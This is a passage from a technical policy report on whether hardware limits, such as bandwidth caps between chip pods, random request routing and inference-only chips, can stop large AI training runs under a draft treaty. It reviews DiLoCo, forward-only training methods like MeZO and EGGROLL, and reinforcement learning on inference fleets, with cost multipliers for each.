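| | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in each group | 128 H100s | 2 A100s | 72 in a GB200 rack |
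| Cap on the group's link | 1 Mb/s | 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | 1 Gb/s |
| Cap divided by number of chips | 0.008 Mb/s | 4 Mb/s | 14 Mb/s |
| Time to load the example model (140 GB) | 13 days | 39 hours | 19 minutes |
| Time to send one exchange (35 GB) | 3.2 days | 9.7 hours | 4.7 minutes |

At 1 Mb/s, Meta's 405-billion-weight model would take about 75 days to load. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that gives the pod a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could also use that connection to synchronize training, and at 400 Gb/s, one exchange for the example model would take less than a second.

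But a single exchange every 48 hours isn't very useful. A pod of 128 H100s would complete more than 5,000 steps of 4 million tokens in that time, far more than the 500 steps between exchanges in the DiLoCo tests. The switch is a bigger risk if the fast connection stays open for hours, because the pods could then train together normally.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest other ways to load models, such as allowing rare bursts or limiting the total data over a longer period. They also point out that loading a model only sends data into the pod, whereas training sends data both ways. A regulator could therefore allow fast transfers into the pod but strictly cap what leaves it. Each pod could then receive new shared weights quickly but would still have to send its own changes slowly.

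Some companies have their own reason to limit outgoing traffic, since doing so makes a model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic's security measures already include such a limit, but it covers a different boundary from the one between pods. A limit around a whole data center would protect the weights but would not slow traffic between the pods inside.

The safest option Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe is to send every model through a server the inspectors trust. The server would check that the model was on an approved list before passing it on. This would also prevent an operator from loading updated weights after each round of training, but inspectors would have to approve every new version of a model.

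### Lucid Computing's random router

Lucid Computing chose a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack by estimating the most traffic that honest users could need. A GB200 rack serving a model of 6 trillion weights could process about 450,000 prompt tokens a second. Sent as text, these tokens take 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. Prompts full of images could take 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap allows 125 MB/s, averaged over a minute, so it gives honest users at least twice the bandwidth they need.

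This bandwidth cap is too high to stop training by itself. The design also limits each rack's memory, as described earlier, and adds a router that sends every request to a random rack in a group of at least 100. The racks can't contact one another directly.

Lucid Computing's example of a prohibited run is training a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size of the model the racks serve. Its training state would fill 16 racks even if the operator used all their host memory, so DiLoCo alone wouldn't work. The operator would have to build a pipeline in which each rack holds some of the layers. But only one rack in 16 would hold the layers that come next, so the operator would have to send the same activations an average of 16 times before they reached such a rack.

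The resulting multiplier is at least:

T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × B)

T is the number of tokens a rack could process per second without the cap, which Lucid Computing puts at 12,000. S is the number of pipeline stages, here 16, so each token crosses 15 boundaries going forward and 15 going back. Each crossing transfers b = 32 kB. B is the cap of 125 MB/s, and f is the fraction of racks that can use the data, here 1/16. The result is about 1,500. Compressing the activations to a quarter of their size reduces it to about 370, which Lucid Computing reports as at least 350.

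The formula and its inputs come from Lucid Computing's Claude-generated appendix. The appendix claims only that the multiplier is at least 100, because an unusually narrow model with better compression could lower it to about 140. When the company published these estimates, it had not built the design or had anyone try to defeat it.

The appendix seems to overstate the rack's peak 8-bit speed. Its figure of 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second appears to be NVIDIA's figure for sparse matrices, in which half the numbers are zero. The rack does about half as many operations a second on ordinary matrices, so training without the cap would be slower than the appendix assumes, and the multipliers should be about half as large, or roughly 185 instead of 370. The duration of the restricted run doesn't change, because the links determine it. The appendix estimates that 10,000 racks would need about four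 years for a restricted run of 10²⁷ operations.

The estimate depends much more on the router. If the operator could choose which racks shared a router, they could put the same layers on every rack in that group, so any rack the router picked would be the right one. The appendix estimates that the multiplier would fall to between 90 and 220, or to about 25 with compression. The run on 10,000 racks would then take about three months instead of four years.

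Lucid Computing's answer is to have auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to load different layers onto each rack, which would take 30 to 70 hours through the capped link. Weekly reshuffles would raise the multiplier only from about 25 to about 40, because most of the 168-hour week would still be left for training, although the appendix suggests that even these would be a serious burden. Daily reshuffles would work much better, because the operator couldn't finish moving the layers before the next one.

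Random routing also makes inference more expensive. A user's second message will probably go to a rack without the KV cache from the first, so the chips have to process the whole conversation again. If an AI agent calls the model 50 times and adds the same amount of text each time, the chips process about 25 times as much prompt text as they would with a saved cache. Lucid Computing's traffic estimate allows for the repeated text, but the operator still has to pay for the extra chip-hours.

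The racks would also have to do nothing except answer requests. Programs outside the rack would run web searches and code for the model, then send the results back as new requests. Lucid Computing calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers, though it expects that many existing services could adapt with modest changes.

### Models that fit inside one pod

Random routing does little to hinder training when a whole model fits in one rack. With DiLoCo, every rack needs the same averaged weight changes, so it doesn't matter which rack the router chooses. The operator can encode these changes so that each rack reconstructs them from almost any large enough set of pieces. Racks can send out their own changes disguised as answers to users.

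The cap doesn't help much either. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, a GB200 rack would take about 12 seconds to train the example model for one step of 4 million tokens. One 35 GB exchange takes 4.7 minutes at 1 Gb/s, enough time for 24 steps. DiLoCo can train for 100 steps or more between exchanges, so the racks could send their changes while they keep training. Apart from any loss in quality, the multiplier would be close to 1.

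This holds for any dense model that fits in the rack, because the computation per step and the size of the exchange both grow in proportion to the number of weights. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way because they have more weights to exchange for the same amount of computation. Lucid Computing says its cap and router would prevent efficient training across racks even for models that fit in one rack, which seems too optimistic for dense models.

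A cap of 1 MB/s would be more effective. If each rack trained on 4 million tokens per step and exchanged changes every 500 steps, it would finish those steps in 1.6 hours, but the exchange would take 9.7 hours. The multiplier would be about 6. With many racks, the developer might have to give each one smaller batches to keep the total batch from getting too large. At 400,000 tokens per rack, the multiplier would be about 60. Adapters are much easier to exchange, since a rank-16 adapter for the example model takes 410 MB, which a 1 MB/s link can carry in seven minutes.

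No cap on a pod's outside links can stop it from training alone. One GB200 rack could do 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about 80 days. A pod of 128 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic would take about seven and a half months, but it would need more than 20 years to pre-train Meta's 405-billion-weight model. A strict cap could therefore prevent the largest training runs but couldn't enforce the treaty's limit by itself.

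Smaller pods would make training harder. The commentary on the draft treaty estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But those chips have only 1.28 TB of HBM in total, far too little to serve Lucid Computing's 6-trillion-weight model.

### Keeping the links out

Software can't remove a cap that relies on missing links between pods, but adding those links is far easier than altering a chip. Chips inside a pod still have fast ports that connect them to one another, and a technician could use these to connect two pods. A data center that used to train models may also have suitable switches and cables in storage. If the cap is only a setting in equipment that can run faster, the operator may be able to remove it without changing the wiring.

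Inspectors would therefore have to check much more than the speed of the official link. Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras, random visits and checks on the supply of network equipment, so that nobody can sell a fast cable as an approved slow one. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A hidden radio link of as little as 500 Mb/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could allow distributed training. Lucid Computing also recommends opening the machines at least once to look for undeclared wireless parts.

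This level of inspection suits the draft treaty better than an export rule, because the treaty provides for continuous verification at declared sites. An exporter would need something more like the Fixed Set, with the limit built into the hardware.

Scher and Thiergart see the ease of changing network equipment as both an advantage and a weakness. A country could restore the fast links without replacing its chips if large training runs became safe, but it could also do so after leaving the treaty, and its chips would then be as good for training as before.

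## Training with forward passes only

In low-communication training, each group of chips still computes weight changes with a backward pass and sends them to other groups. Some methods need neither step. The operator makes small random changes to the model's weights, runs the model on some text and checks whether the error went up or down. Repeating this many times shows roughly which changes help. Researchers call this zeroth-order training because it uses only the value of the error, not its derivative.

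The idea is decades old, but theory suggested that it would be impractically slow for large models. In 2023, however, researchers found that it could fine-tune models with billions of weights.

### Estimating the gradient from two runs

The standard method runs the model twice for each random nudge:

g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / (2ε) · z

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and L(θ) is the model's error on a batch of text. The random direction z has one random number per weight, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the nudge. The fraction measures how quickly the error changes along z. Multiplying it by z gives an estimate of the whole gradient.

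Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its error is a² + 2b². When both weights are 1, the error is 3 and the true gradient is (2, 4). Let ε be 0.1 and z be (1, −1).

- The first run uses the weights (1.1, 0.9) and gives an error of 2.83.
- The second run uses (0.9, 1.1) and gives an error of 3.23.
- The fraction is (2.83 − 3.23) / 0.2 = −2.
- The estimate is −2 × (1, −1) = (−2, 2).

This estimate has the wrong sign for a. But if the optimizer subtracts a tenth of it from the weights, they become (1.2, 0.8) and the error falls to 2.72, because the change in b lowers the error more than the change in a raises it. Subtracting a tenth of the true gradient would have cut the error to 1.36.

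If z had been (1, 1), the estimate would have been (6, 6). The two estimates average to (2, 4), the true gradient. The method is therefore right on average, and testing more directions makes the estimate more accurate.

Evolution strategies are a closely related family of methods. They make copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy, and move the model's weights toward those of the copies that scored well. The score can be anything the operator can measure, such as the number of math problems a copy solves.

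### What the chip no longer needs

The chip no longer has to store activations or compute dX and dW, so software doesn't need access to the middle of the network. Joining all the layers together would therefore prevent a backward pass but not this kind of training.

Storing z would take as much memory as the weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called MeZO that avoids this. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. MeZO stores only the seed and regenerates z each time it nudges, restores or updates the weights. This lets one 80 GB NVIDIA A100 train a model with 30 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion using Adam. The basic version keeps no optimizer state, and a version that imitates Adam can recompute the running averages from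 past seeds and scores.

Seeds also remove most of the communication between copies of the model. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes EGGROLL, a method in which every worker has the others' seeds and sends out only its score. Each worker then regenerates all the nudges and computes the same update. With 8,192 nudged copies and four bytes per score, the scores total 33 kB per step, which would take about a quarter of a second to send even under Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s cap. Only the chips that share one copy of a model still need fast links.

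Malladi and colleagues calculate that a record of the whole training run would also be small, taking less than 0.1 MB for 20,000 steps on a 66-billion-weight model. Anyone with the original model could use this record to rebuild the trained one without the training data.

Low-precision arithmetic is enough for most of the work, with two complications. The errors from the two runs may differ only in the third decimal place, but BF16 numbers just above 2 are 0.016 apart, so the software has to add up the error in a wider format. This is a small job that the host processor can do. The nudges can also be too small for the weights' number format. In FP8, for example, rounding may erase or double a nudge of 0.001 to a weight near 0.02.

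EGGROLL offers a way around the second problem by keeping the nudge separate from the weights. For a weight matrix W, it makes each nudge from two random lists of numbers, a and b, and computes:

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

Here x is the layer's input and σ sets the size of the nudge. In the 70-billion-weight example model, a large feedforward matrix needs only 36,864 random numbers per nudge instead of 235 million. Each nudge works like a very small adapter, so the chip can test many in one batch, much as a server handles customers with different adapters. Sarkar and colleagues reached up to 91% of ordinary inference speed this way.

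The chip must still have some writable weights. If the model is built into the chip, a writable adapter or prefix would be enough, and MeZO works with both.

### How the noise grows

In the two-weight example, the squared error of each estimate was as large as the squared length of the gradient. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give the general rule for random directions made of 1s and −1s:

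squared error of the estimate / squared length of the gradient = (d − 1) / n

The model has d weights, and the operator averages over n directions. With one direction, the ratio for the example model is about 70 billion.

*Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same problem as the angle between the estimate and the gradient. If the estimate pointed exactly along the gradient, the cosine of that angle would be 1. The cosine's average size is instead about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights. This is 0.00004 for a model with 355 million weights and would be 0.000003 for the example model.

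To make the noise no larger than the gradient, the operator would need about as many directions as the model has weights. Each direction takes two forward passes, or 4 operations per weight per token, compared with 6 for an ordinary training step. The example model has 70 billion weights, so its multiplier would be 70 billion × 4/6, or about 47 billion.

Taking many small, noisy steps instead doesn't avoid this extra computation in the worst case. Malladi and colleagues show that noise reduces the largest safe step by a factor of (d + n − 1)/n, so training takes that many times more steps. Doubling the number of weights also quadruples the computation per step, because the model needs twice as many directions and each forward pass takes twice as much computation.

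### Why fine-tuning is much cheaper than this

Malladi and colleagues argue that most of the noise is harmless when the model has already learned a lot. A step lowers the error according to the slope, but can also raise it where the slope changes quickly. Noise in any direction does damage if the error curves equally in every direction, but when it curves in only a few, the optimizer can move far in the others with little effect on the error.

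Their measure of this is the effective rank:

r = sum of the curvatures in all directions / largest curvature

If 100 directions are equally curved and all the others are flat, r is 100 however many weights the model has. The slowdown then depends on r instead of d. Malladi and colleagues couldn't measure r for a large model because it would have taken too much computation. But they found that training only an adapter was not much faster than training all the weights, which fits their explanation.

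The argument assumes that the model has already had a lot of training and that the new task resembles what it learned. MeZO worked only when the researchers phrased each task as a prompt that looked like ordinary text.

In the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, on 1,000 examples for each of 11 tasks. MeZO came within 1 percentage point of Adam or beat it on 7 of them. This count slightly favors MeZO because the researchers used the best of its three versions. On one test of whether a passage supports a claim, MeZO scored 69.6% and Adam 83.9%.

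MeZO took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for Adam. If both used the same batch size, MeZO did about 21 times as much arithmetic. Yet on a 30-billion-weight model, Malladi and colleagues found MeZO used half as many GPU-hours. Each MeZO step was 7.74 times as fast and used an eighth as many GPUs, so it took about 1/62 of the GPU time. Less arithmetic per step accounts for only a factor of 1.5 in that difference. Most of the rest is probably because their Adam software used its GPUs inefficiently, and they warn that the result depends heavily on the implementation. For well-written software, the factor of around 21 is a better guide to how much more GPU time MeZO needs.

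MeZO also worked on a model with 66 billion weights. It raised the model's score on a reading comprehension test from 48.1 to 85.0, although putting examples in the prompt instead gave 81.3.

Later methods need less computation. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) reports that testing many directions per step over fewer steps outperformed MeZO with less computation. In *AGZO* (2026), a 1-billion-weight model's average score on six tasks was 0.593 before training, 0.703 after training with MeZO, 0.709 with the paper's own forward-only method and 0.738 with backpropagation (training with a backward pass).

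### Evolution strategies for reasoning

Forward-only training is more competitive in reinforcement learning, where gradient-based methods also have to generate many answers and work from noisy gradient estimates.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They tested just 30 nudged copies at each step. They compared their results with those of PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods that use gradients. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, using the better of two settings for GRPO.

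| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The researchers used the same evolution strategy settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each one. A population of 30 is surprisingly small for billions of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) explains this much as Malladi and colleagues do: once the noise is small enough that curvature does no significant harm, a larger population adds little, even though the noise is still far larger than the useful part of the update.

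The noise does move the weights a long way. That paper reports that *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found the weights drift almost exactly as far as a random walk would take them. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats this drift as a reason to search a much smaller space, because nearly every random direction is close to 90° from the useful one.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) criticizes Qiu and colleagues for relying mostly on one dataset and not thoroughly analyzing how the models degraded as training continued. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes the claim that drift itself causes forgetting. Its models largely kept their other abilities when trained with suitable settings, and it attributes the earlier losses to overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely. Qiu and colleagues' original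 results still show that the method can teach a narrow skill.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL on harder problems by training RWKV-7, a language model that doesn't need a KV cache. They used the memory this saves to test more nudges. A version with 1.5 billion weights solved 35% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 23% when trained with GRPO on the same hardware for the same time. A version with 14 billion weights improved from 7% to 33% on AIME25, a set of competition math problems, after 12 hours of training on 32 GPUs. On Qwen models, which are transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

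EGGROLL runs the model twice for each random direction. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) run it once and compare the score with the average for the other directions, which halves the squared error for the same number of runs. They trained Qwen3-14B on math problems with two H100s for about 29 hours. The trained model solved 52.8% of the test problems, compared with 44.7% when trained with the original EGGROLL for the same time. Adam's training state for this model would take 224 GB at 16 bytes per weight, more than the 160 GB of memory the two H100s have.

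EGGROLL's simple nudges make the noise only slightly worse. For a matrix 4,096 numbers wide, they add 0.098% to the squared error. The size of the nudges matters much more. In tests on two smaller models, quadrupling it cut the average score by 70 to 100%.

### Phones and other small devices

Developers of phones and other small devices want forward-only training because it lets a model learn from a user's data without the data leaving the device. *TerMeZO* (2026), for example, adapts MeZO to models whose weights can take only three values. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 after rounding its weights to 8-bit integers. Rounding had left the model unable to solve any of the test's math problems, and training restored some of that ability.

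But an inference chip may not need these methods. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system for the neural processors in Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone chips. The processors' inference interface doesn't support computing dX, so the system uses custom code that computes it from the weights already on the processor, without storing a transposed copy. The phone's CPU trains the adapter and runs the optimizer. As with Apple's Neural Engine, the limit was in the software, so the chip could use ordinary backpropagation and avoid the noise of forward-only training.

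### Starting from random weights

Pre-training is much harder. Ma and colleagues compared a MeZO-style method with AdamW for training a 355-million-weight model from scratch. AdamW brought the error below 3.0, while the forward-only run stalled near 8.5 after the first few thousand steps. Giving equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would produce an error of about 10.8, so the forward-only model had learned very little.

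*EA4LLM* (2025) reports using an evolution strategy with a population of 30 to reduce the error of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and calls this pre-training. A falling error is weak evidence that the method can produce a useful model, since the error in Ma and colleagues' run also fell before it stalled.

Sarkar and colleagues had more success with a tiny model and a huge population. They pre-trained a recurrent network with six layers, each 256 numbers wide, using only integer arithmetic and 8-bit weights. With a population of 1,048,576 nudged copies per step, the network's error reached 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation. Guessing every byte with equal probability would give 8. A population of two, similar to MeZO's two runs, did much worse.

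The large population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. This is the closest thing to a measured multiplier for pre-training, but the comparison is rough. The two models had different designs, and the transformer baseline used plain gradient descent, which is usually much worse than Adam for transformers. The baseline also trained on only 16 sequences at a time, which probably left most of the GPU idle. A stronger baseline would give a larger multiplier.

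Chaubard and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by splitting the model into parts that train separately. Each part has its own portion of the text and its own error, so nudges to one part don't add noise to the others. With N equal parts, this cuts the relative noise by about a factor of N. However, the parts can't learn from one another, and the system combines their predictions only at inference.

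The experiments used models with about 8.4 million weights and took roughly 150 GPU-hours for each. A model divided into two separate parts reached 2.5 bits per byte, against 2.9 to 3.0 for an undivided model and 3.2 for EGGROLL. For the undivided model, testing 1,024 directions per step gave the same result as testing 64, because the extra tests left time for fewer updates. The paper also mentions KronZO, which other researchers have used to pre-train GPT-2 Small, a model with about 124 million weights.

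Inference chips may be more useful for assisting a run that uses backpropagation. Ma and colleagues propose that one machine compute exact gradients while idle servers estimate the curvature with forward passes. The training machine uses the curvature to decide how far to move each weight, which requires only rough estimates. In their experiment, AdamW trained a 770-million-weight model for 20,000 steps in 7.5 hours, and the proposed method reached the same error in 3.9 hours. They simulated the servers on the same eight H100s and assumed that moving data between machines would not be the main bottleneck.

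This arrangement needs much more communication than sharing scores does. At every step, the training machine sends out the latest weights and receives data the size of a full gradient, so a bandwidth cap would make the arrangement impractical.

### Which gaps these methods close

In principle, forward-only methods let a chip train with the same memory, arithmetic precision and links between chips that it needs for inference. They still require rewritable weights, though for fine-tuning only an adapter's weights need to be rewritable. Researchers have shown that forward-only fine-tuning works for simple language tasks on models with up to 66 billion weights and for math on models with up to 14 billion.

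The extra computation would do little to prevent fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning of the example model on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. With a multiplier of 21, fine-tuning with forward passes only would still take less than a tenth of the 10²² operations at which monitoring would start under the draft treaty. A chip without a backward pass could therefore still be used for fine-tuning unless its designer also removed writable weights and adapters.

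In pre-training, however, forward-only methods have worked only on small models, and with poor results. If Sarkar and colleagues' factor of 180 applied to the example model, a 44-day run would take almost 22 years on the same pod. The real multiplier would probably be much higher, because the noise grows with the number of weights. If a hardware limit forced an operator to pre-train with forward passes alone, the operator could not train a leading model with any method demonstrated so far.

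## Reinforcement learning and models that learn while in use

Much of reinforcement learning already consists of forward passes, although forward passes alone are a poor way to pre-train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data, and the chips that generate it do the same work as chips answering users. Only the chips that use this data to update the weights have to compute gradients.

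### One round of reinforcement learning

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide each round into four stages:

1. Generation: the current model attempts every problem in a batch several times.
2. Scoring: a program checks the answers or tests the code, or another model grades them.
3. Update: the training chips compute gradients from the scored attempts and change the weights.
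4. Refresh: the training chips send the new weights to the generating chips.

GRPO, one of the common methods, compares attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt an advantage:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect attempt has an advantage of −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the incorrect attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

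The update is ordinary training, so it needs a backward pass and memory for gradients and optimizer state. The other stages don't need a backward pass. Because each update changes the model, the chips that generate attempts have to produce new ones every round.

### How much of the work is generation

Generation usually takes most of the time. It took 63 to 87% of each round in the three production workloads described in *Seer* (2025), and 65 to 72% in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026). Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies that put generation's share at about 70% to over 90%, but in their own tests they measured 49%, or 58% when the model reasoned at greater length.

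The length of the attempts explains much of this variation. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes training models with 8 and 30 billion weights in two stages, with longer attempts in the second. Generation's share of the time rose from 37% in the first stage to 80.8% in the second for the smaller model, and from 23% to 86.6% for the larger one. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

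These shares measure time rather than arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes 2 operations per weight and training on it takes 6, so generation would account for only a quarter of the operations if the training chips used every token once. Generation takes a larger share of the time because HBM bandwidth limits decoding, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes.

A chip designed for inference is therefore well suited to most of the work. One example is NVIDIA's H20, which the company could sell in China when US rules barred the H100. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, the H20 is not particularly fast at training but is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning and synthetic data had made inference chips critical for developing leading models. Among other measures, it suggested regulating chips by memory bandwidth, as the 2026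 export rule now does.

### INTELLECT-2

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe a run that used separate machines for generation and training. Their company, Prime Intellect, started with QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors used their own GPUs to generate attempts at math and programming problems, and a central cluster did all the training. Each round produced 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. The cluster then updated the weights eight times, using 512 attempts each time.

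Sending the new weights to the contributors took about 14 minutes on average. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough checked attempts came back about 22 minutes later, and the cluster took another 22 minutes to train on them. These stages overlapped, so the cluster's GPUs were rarely idle, but the contributors used weights from at least two rounds earlier. In a test on a 1.5-billion-weight model, delays of up to four rounds didn't slow learning.

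The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster. If this figure counts operations actually performed, the machines generated about 13 tokens for every token the cluster trained on. One reason is that the system discarded problems on which every attempt got the same score, then kept generating attempts until it had a full batch. Jaghouar and colleagues expect inference's share of the computation to grow, because a model needs more attempts to solve harder problems.

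The table shows their results as percentages. AIME24 and AIME25 are math competitions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (starting model) | 76.6 | 64.8 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 83.4 |
| INTELLECT-2 | 78.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 81.5 |
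| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 71.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-R1-Distill-32B | 69.9 | 58.4 | 55.1 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

The gains over QwQ-32B were small, and the IFEval score fell. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) explains that QwQ-32B was hard to improve because it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that the work can be divided this way, but weak evidence of how much capability an inference fleet could add.

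Developers also divide the work inside ordinary clusters. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes runs with 8 GPUs for training and 16 for generation.

### Sending out new weights

The chips that generate outputs for reinforcement learning need weights that can be rewritten, and those weights must be updated often. A chip with a built-in model could therefore take part only if the operator trained an adapter. INTELLECT-2's weights totaled 62 GB, and the contributors received them at about 590 Mb/s.

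Much less data has to go back. If each of the 4,096 attempts had 10,000 tokens, together they would take only 82 MB at two bytes per token. A cap on the data leaving a pod would hardly affect generation, because the attempts are about the same size as answers to users.

The refreshes can also be much smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights keep the same BF16 value after each update. Updates in reinforcement learning are typically around 3 × 10⁻⁶, too small to change most BF16 weights in a single step. They add up in the master weights, but the training chips only need to send the BF16 values that have changed. For a 7-billion-weight model, sending only those values cut the refresh from 14 GB to 140 MB and gave the generating chips exactly the same weights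 as a full refresh. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports savings of up to about 100 times.

Miahi and Belilovsky didn't test models with more than 7 billion weights. If the same saving held for the 70-billion-weight example model, a refresh would take 1.4 GB. Even a link capped at 1 MB/s could carry that much data in 23 minutes, about as long as a round of INTELLECT-2.

A limit on how often weights can change might be a bigger obstacle. INTELLECT-2's contributors received new weights two or three times an hour, while a company serving a finished model might replace it every few weeks. If the generating chips could load new weights only once a week, the training chips would have to learn from very old attempts or make a few large updates. But the limit would also have to cover adapters, and a company serving many customers may switch between them constantly.

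### What an inference-only fleet cannot do

An inference-only fleet can write and score attempts, but other chips have to turn them into new weights, unless the operator uses a forward-only method such as an evolution strategy. Suppose generation takes a share g of a run's chip-hours, and a hardware limit makes the rest of the work take M times as many. If the limit doesn't slow generation, the chip-hour multiplier for the whole run is:

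g + (1 − g)M

| Generation's share of chip-hours | Multiplier if M is 10 | Multiplier if M is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (as in pre-training) | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 70% | 3.7 | 30.7 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 10.9 |

A limit that would make pre-training take 10 times as many chip-hours might therefore only double or quadruple the chip-hours for reinforcement learning.

The operator may also own some unrestricted chips. If generation normally takes 70% of the chip-hours, moving it to inference-only chips lets the unrestricted chips support a training run 3.3 times as large. A country that imported inference-only chips could therefore do more training with the unrestricted chips it already had.

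The training side can be small. A 32-billion-weight model has 512 GB of training state, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s, though activations need space too. Miahi and Belilovsky also showed that several groups of training chips can work together over slow links. They combined DiLoCo with reinforcement learning and cut the size of each exchange for a 7-billion-weight model from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. The results matched ordinary DiLoCo on four models.

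Anyone limiting the number of operations used in training would have to decide whether to count generation. In INTELLECT-2, the training cluster did less than a fifth of the computation.

### Synthetic data and smaller models

An inference fleet can also generate training data for a different model. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Qwen-R1-Distill-32B, in the table above, is a student of DeepSeek-R1. It has about a twentieth as many weights, but its score on every test was 86 to 91% of DeepSeek-R1's. The table doesn't show how much of the student's performance came from distillation, because it has no scores for the student before distillation.

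Generating the data can take more computation than training the student. If the 70-billion-weight example model generates 1 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion weights, generation takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations and training takes 4.8 × 10²². The inference fleet would perform about three-quarters of the operations. The training would exceed the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring but stay well below its threshold for a ban.

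Ansari describes how a developer could use distillation to get around a limit on training computation. The developer trains a teacher model above the limit, never deploys it, and sells a student model trained below the limit. A treaty that prevented developers from training such a teacher would still leave existing models available as teachers.

Hardware can't easily prevent an inference chip from producing this data, because the outputs are ordinary text. But training the student still requires chips that can train. There is also little reason to expect a student that copies its teacher's answers to become better than the teacher, though an operator can improve the data by generating many answers and keeping only those that pass a test.

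### Weights that change during inference

Some models blur the distinction from the other direction by changing weights while they answer a user. The simplest have fast-weight layers, which store information about earlier tokens in a matrix instead of a growing KV cache. Each token has a key k and a value v, and the layer adjusts its matrix S so that multiplying it by k gives something closer to v. One common rule is:

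S ← S − η(Sk − v)kᵀ

The number η sets the size of the change. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Sk − v‖². For example, let S start at zero, η be 1, k be (1, 0) and v be (3, 5). After the update, multiplying S by k gives (3, 5). If a later token has the same key but a value of (4, 1), the next update replaces (3, 5) with (4, 1). RWKV-7, the language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained with EGGROLL, uses a more general version of this rule.

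Strictly speaking, the layer is training, since it computes weight changes from data and applies them. But S does the job of a KV cache, and the operator can discard it when the conversation ends. The model's main weights stay fixed. The update doesn't need a backward pass through the network, because the error depends only on that layer.

Test-time training can go further and run a backward pass during inference. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model whose attention covers only recent tokens. As the model reads a long text, it is trained to predict that text. This updates some of its feedforward weights, which lets it retain information its attention can no longer reach. A version with 3 billion weights benefited as much from longer texts as a transformer with full attention, and was 2.7 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens.

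A ban on backward passes would stop this model from learning as it reads, so it would lose most of the information outside its attention window. The operator could switch to an ordinary transformer, but would lose the extra speed on long texts. Fast-weight layers would still work, because they need only the kinds of multiplication that inference chips already do.

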